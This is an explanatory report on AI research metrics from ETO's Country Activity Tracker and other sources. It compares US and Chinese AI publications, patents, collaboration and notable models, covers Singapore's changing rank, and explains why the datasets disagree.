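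ETO used to have better data on workers, but for companies instead of countries. Its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT) covered 691 companies in December 2024. The dataset behind PARAT, *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, used public LinkedIn profiles that the data company Revelio Labs had sorted into about 1,000 job roles. CSET researchers picked out the roles most likely to involve AI. To count as an AI worker, a person needed a role in data science or technical research and, depending on the position, either a doctorate related to AI or a degree in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering.

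ETO last updated the workforce figures in late 2024, well before it closed PARAT. The final version of the dataset, from October 2025, is still available to download, but adding up its workforce figures by country would not give national totals. It covers only selected companies and lists each one by its headquarters, so an engineer working for Google in Switzerland would count toward the American total. It also leaves out people at universities and government laboratories. The data are weakest for China and Russia, which block LinkedIn, though these are the countries where a comparison with the United States would be most useful. ETO advises "extreme caution" with the workforce figures for any company outside the United States.

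## What has the tool been used to show about the United States, China and other countries?

From 2017 to 2022, China produced more AI articles than the United States, but American researchers wrote a larger share of the most-cited ones. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports both results, using the Research Almanac, which draws on the same corpus as CAT. Of about 1.2 million AI articles, 25% had authors in China, 18% in the United States and 17% in Europe. Among the 10% of articles with the most citations in each publication year, 36% had American authors and 31% had Chinese authors.

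The American lead in the most-cited AI research has since narrowed, at least by one count. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, 64 of the top 100 for 2021 had American authors and 33 had Chinese authors. For 2024, 46 had American authors and 41 had Chinese authors. The 2024 list may still change as newer papers collect citations.

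According to the same chapter, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. But American patents received 52% of the citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, compared with 30% for Chinese patents.

The United States leads in private investment. In CSET's figures for 2019, American companies attracted several times as much as Chinese ones. Those figures are too old to show the size of the gap today, but the United States is probably still ahead. Digital Science, a research technology company, rated the American AI startup scene the strongest in July 2025, but thought China was catching up fast.

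### Comparing two editions

Our World in Data has republished CAT's research figures in several editions, each covering nine years. Its *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2025), from April, covers 2014 to 2022, and its *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), from October, covers 2015 to 2023. Both describe the data as "English- and Chinese-language" publications, but the April 2026 edition, which covers 2016 to 2024, includes only articles with an English title or abstract.

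The October 2025 description was probably out of date, because ETO had lost access to CNKI, its main source of Chinese-language articles, around November 2023. The change in wording therefore probably doesn't mean that these articles disappeared from the data between October 2025 and April 2026. The notes to the October 2025 edition contain other outdated text. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025), from the same month, names The Lens and PATSTAT as patent sources in one place and Dimensions, a different database, in another.

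The data may also have changed, because ETO updated CAT in December 2025, between the two editions. Our World in Data's notes do not give the size of any revisions, but users can measure them by downloading both editions and comparing the years they share, 2016 to 2023. A drop mainly in China's figures would suggest that ETO had removed Chinese-language articles. Changes across many countries would fit better with ETO's new method of matching organizations to countries or its removal of Web of Science.

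Patents need to be compared separately. The October 2025 edition covers 2015 to 2020, and Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 2016 to 2021, so the editions share only five years. Patent data are also limited outside the largest economies. Our World in Data does not show a patent total for Africa because CSET's data include too few African countries. The October edition's world total lacked data for more than 100 countries and territories, including Vietnam, Pakistan, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

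Our World in Data calculates its world total for articles by adding up CSET's national figures, so the total includes articles with authors in more than one country more than once. Shares of this total are therefore not comparable with ETO's 25% and 18%, which are shares of all articles.

### Is US–China collaboration falling?

In 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that the number of joint US–China research papers had fallen for the first time in 28 years. Japanese government analysts had found a 5% drop in 2021 across all fields, while international collaboration overall rose by 7%. ETO used CAT to check for a similar drop in AI and found that joint US–China articles had risen by about 3%. Each country was also the other's largest partner in AI research.

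The AI Index for 2023 reported a similar rise in joint work of 2.1%, the smallest since 2010, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The two figures may not be independent, because the AI Index also used CSET's publication data for some years. A 2–3% rise in a fast-growing field means that joint work was becoming a smaller share of it. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* found that the internationally coauthored share of machine learning papers fell from 2020 to 2024 and linked the fall to less collaboration between the United States and China.

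The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* found a clearer break between the two countries, whose collaboration across 74 critical technologies peaked in 2019. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter in 2024, though the United States remained China's largest partner.

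ASPI's method partly explains why its results look worse than CAT's. CAT gives every joint article the same weight. ASPI gives less weight to a joint article when it has authors from other countries too, so one American and one Chinese author working alone count for more than the same pair working with three Germans. ASPI also adjusts for growth in research by calculating "collaboration intensity":

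intensity = weighted joint output ÷ √(country A's output × country B's output)

ASPI found that the intensity of US–China collaboration was gradually returning to its 2005 level. Intensity can fall even when joint work grows. For example, if two countries' weighted joint output rises from 100 to 120 articles while each country's total output rises from 1,000 to 1,500, their joint work grows by 20% but its intensity falls from 10% to 8%.

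The adjustment for growth does not explain everything, since ASPI's weighted volume also fell after 2019 without it. But that result combines 74 technologies, and the trend in AI could have been different. ASPI attributes the decline partly to American policies such as the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. The timing fits, though the pandemic disrupted travel and joint work soon afterward.

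*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) studied collaboration and citations from 2000 to 2021 and found that Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain had all built closer ties with both the United States and China. Japan's ties grew faster with China, and France's grew faster with the United States. India's international collaborations and citations grew so quickly that the study suggests it may be becoming a new center of AI research.

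### Singapore's changing rank

*Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (Goode, Kim and Deng, 2023), a CSET study, used CAT data from December 2022 to compare Singapore with other countries. Singapore ranked 15th in the world by citations to its AI research, with 877,650, 12th by AI patent applications, with 661, and 14th by AI patents granted, with 297.

A later study commissioned by the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, a government body, also used CAT. *AI Research in Singapore* (Verstappen, 2025) ranked the country 13th by citations and 18th by number of articles. Goode and colleagues had ranked it 15th by citations, so it rose two places on that measure. The other ranks cannot be compared, because Goode and colleagues gave none for articles and Verstappen gave none for patents.

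The rise could reflect better or more widely read research, but it could also come from changes in the data. ETO made a major update to the data in November 2023, between the two studies. Verstappen's brief came out in November 2025, a month after another major update, but it describes a corpus that still included Web of Science, so its figures probably predate that update. A country can also move up because a country ranked above it lost articles when ETO changed its sources.

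Rerunning both years in one edition would answer the question for articles but not for citations, because the downloadable citation table groups citations by the year the cited article was published, not the year it was cited. Users can see how often Singapore's 2018 articles have been cited so far, but not how many citations they had by the end of 2022.

CAT's 2022 data appear to contain an error in matching authors to organizations. According to Goode and colleagues, CAT's three most-cited AI research institutions in Singapore were Ngee Ann Polytechnic, the Advanced Digital Sciences Center and the Singapore University of Social Sciences. The list left out the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, the country's two leading research universities. A matching error would not affect the national total if the articles still counted for Singapore, but it supports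 ETO's advice against using CAT to study organizations.

Singapore's patent rank is also uncertain because CAT assigns each patent to the place of first filing. In 2019, Singapore introduced a fast track that cut the wait for an AI patent from 2–4 years to less than six months. Goode and colleagues suggested that the country was already benefiting. But a foreign company that files first in Singapore to get a quick decision adds to Singapore's total even if it did the research elsewhere.

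Singapore's AI researchers collaborate more with mainland China than with the United States. From 2010 to December 2022, 9,834 of Singapore's 28,838 AI articles (34%) had a coauthor in mainland China, and 5,421 (19%) had one in the United States. ETO's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled* found that joint articles with China increased by about 120% from 2016 to 2021, while those with the United States seemed to level off around 2020.

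ETO suggested that Chinese technology companies' expansion in Singapore might have contributed to the growth in Singapore's joint AI research with China, then compared Singapore with other countries in the region. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* shows that joint research with China grew even faster in South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, and only slightly slower in Japan. The main difference was that Singapore already had more joint AI research with China than with the United States in 2016. Australia and Japan did too by 2021, while South Korea and Taiwan still worked more with the United States.

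AI research worldwide also grew by 121% from 2017 to 2022, according to ETO. The periods differ by a year, but Singapore's work with China seems to have grown about as fast as the field. The 120% increase is therefore weak evidence that the two countries' research ties became closer, since it could reflect both doing more AI research.

### Why other datasets give different numbers

China also leads in the number of AI articles in other datasets, but the size of its lead varies widely. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share at almost three times the American share. The ratio is about two and a half in the AI Index and only 1.4 in ETO's older figures.

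| Dataset | Period | China | United States | Counting method |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| ETO | 2017–2022 | 25% | 18% | One whole article for each country |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | One count for each country, with 39% unknown |
| *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* | 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | Each article divided among countries |

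Part of the difference is real change, since the periods run from 2017 to 2025 and China's output has been growing quickly. Missing affiliations explain much of the rest. If the AI Index's unknown articles had the same mix of countries as the known ones, China's share for 2024 would be about 29% and the American share 12%, much closer to the figures in *Trajectories*. That assumption may be wrong. The unknown share jumped in 2024, the same year the American share fell three percentage points to just below India's 7.6%, so it would be risky to conclude that India had overtaken the United States.

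The definition of AI matters even more for the raw totals. Digital Science's announcement of a report based on its Dimensions database, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), gives a total of only 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. The AI Index found about 258,000, counting only work in computer science. A white paper covered in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* found 273,900 in China alone. That paper focused on the use of AI in science, so it probably included many articles from other disciplines. All three counts can be reasonable, but they measure different things, so dividing one dataset's Chinese total by another's world total would give a meaningless share.

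Digital Science, using a narrower count, found that China's output in 2024 matched the combined output of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and that China received over 40% of citation attention worldwide. In the AI Index, China's share of AI citations in 2024 was only 20.6%, just ahead of Europe's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses OpenAlex for its own AI observatory and defines AI research more narrowly than CAT does. According to the OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a computer vision paper counts only if OpenAlex also tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, whereas CAT counts all computer vision papers as AI. ETO found that computer vision made up 32% of AI articles and that Chinese researchers focused on it more than Americans did, so CAT's broader definition probably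 favors China in comparisons with the United States.

The OECD publishes both full and fractional counts. Its fractional count splits credit for each article equally among its authors, so a country with four of six authors gets four-sixths of the credit. The OECD has author affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, so its collaboration figures are probably too low.

The AI Index has changed the source of its publication data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) took its publication figures from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that has since closed. By November 2024, Stanford's tool for ranking countries used CSET's data for journal and conference publications. The AI Index has used OpenAlex since 2025. A trend drawn from old AI Index reports may therefore reflect a change of database. An AI Index report that used CSET data also doesn't independently confirm CAT's figures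 when the two agree.

### Do these counts measure competitiveness?

CAT's counts have the advantage of being open, repeatable and detailed. ETO publishes its national figures and methods, and old versions of the dataset remain available, so a critic can check a claim instead of arguing about an expert's impression. Subfield counts also show differences that an overall rank hides. Verstappen found that Singapore ranked 9th by articles on large language models but 19th in robotics. In natural language processing, it ranked 17th by articles but 9th by citations. ETO found that the United States was slightly ahead of China in natural language processing and further ahead in AI safety, although China led overall.

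Some evidence also suggests that China's patents are worth more than critics assume. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two countries were converging in the scale and direction of their AI inventions. According to *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, investors in both countries valued AI patents more highly than other patents, even when the owner was a Chinese university or state-owned company. This comparison is within each country, so it does not show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one. Chinese inventors cited leading American research far more than Americans cited Chinese research.

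Critics object that these numbers measure the inputs to AI development, not its results. Esposito and Sergi argue in *AI as Statecraft*, Japan Herald's reprint of their June 2026 article, that patents, investment and even counts of AI chips are proxies, and that the outcome depends more on whether countries can get organizations to adopt AI. CAT does not measure adoption, computing power or the quality of AI models, so it cannot be used to test this view.

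One response is to combine activity counts with other measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators, including infrastructure, education and public opinion. The United States came first for 2023 by a large margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom. A composite covers more than CAT, but its ranking depends on how the indicators are weighted. Stanford used weights from a panel of experts and lets users change them. The OECD (2026) has since introduced a composite index of national AI capabilities.

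China publishes about 2.4 times as many articles as the United States, but the United States builds more of the most important models. The AI Index counts these using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects "notable" models for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The chapter's printed version lists 50 notable models for the United States in 2025 and 30 for China. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list. The United States leads by about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

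Anyone judging by article counts would therefore have picked the wrong country. A likely reason is that different organizations publish most of the research and build most of the notable models. Academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, but companies produced almost 92% of notable models in 2025. Papers written entirely by company researchers accounted for only six of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 17 in 2021, although Google and other companies worked on some of the others with outside researchers. So even citations, which are meant to measure quality, are an imperfect guide to who is building the leading systems.

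The notable-model count has weaknesses too. The models are selected by hand, and a small advance counts as much as a major new system. The count also does not measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. ARY News' *China tops AI patents, publications in new Stanford report* (2026) notes that the AI Index found a narrowing performance gap between the two countries' models. China's large research base may have contributed to that, but the counts alone are not enough to tell.
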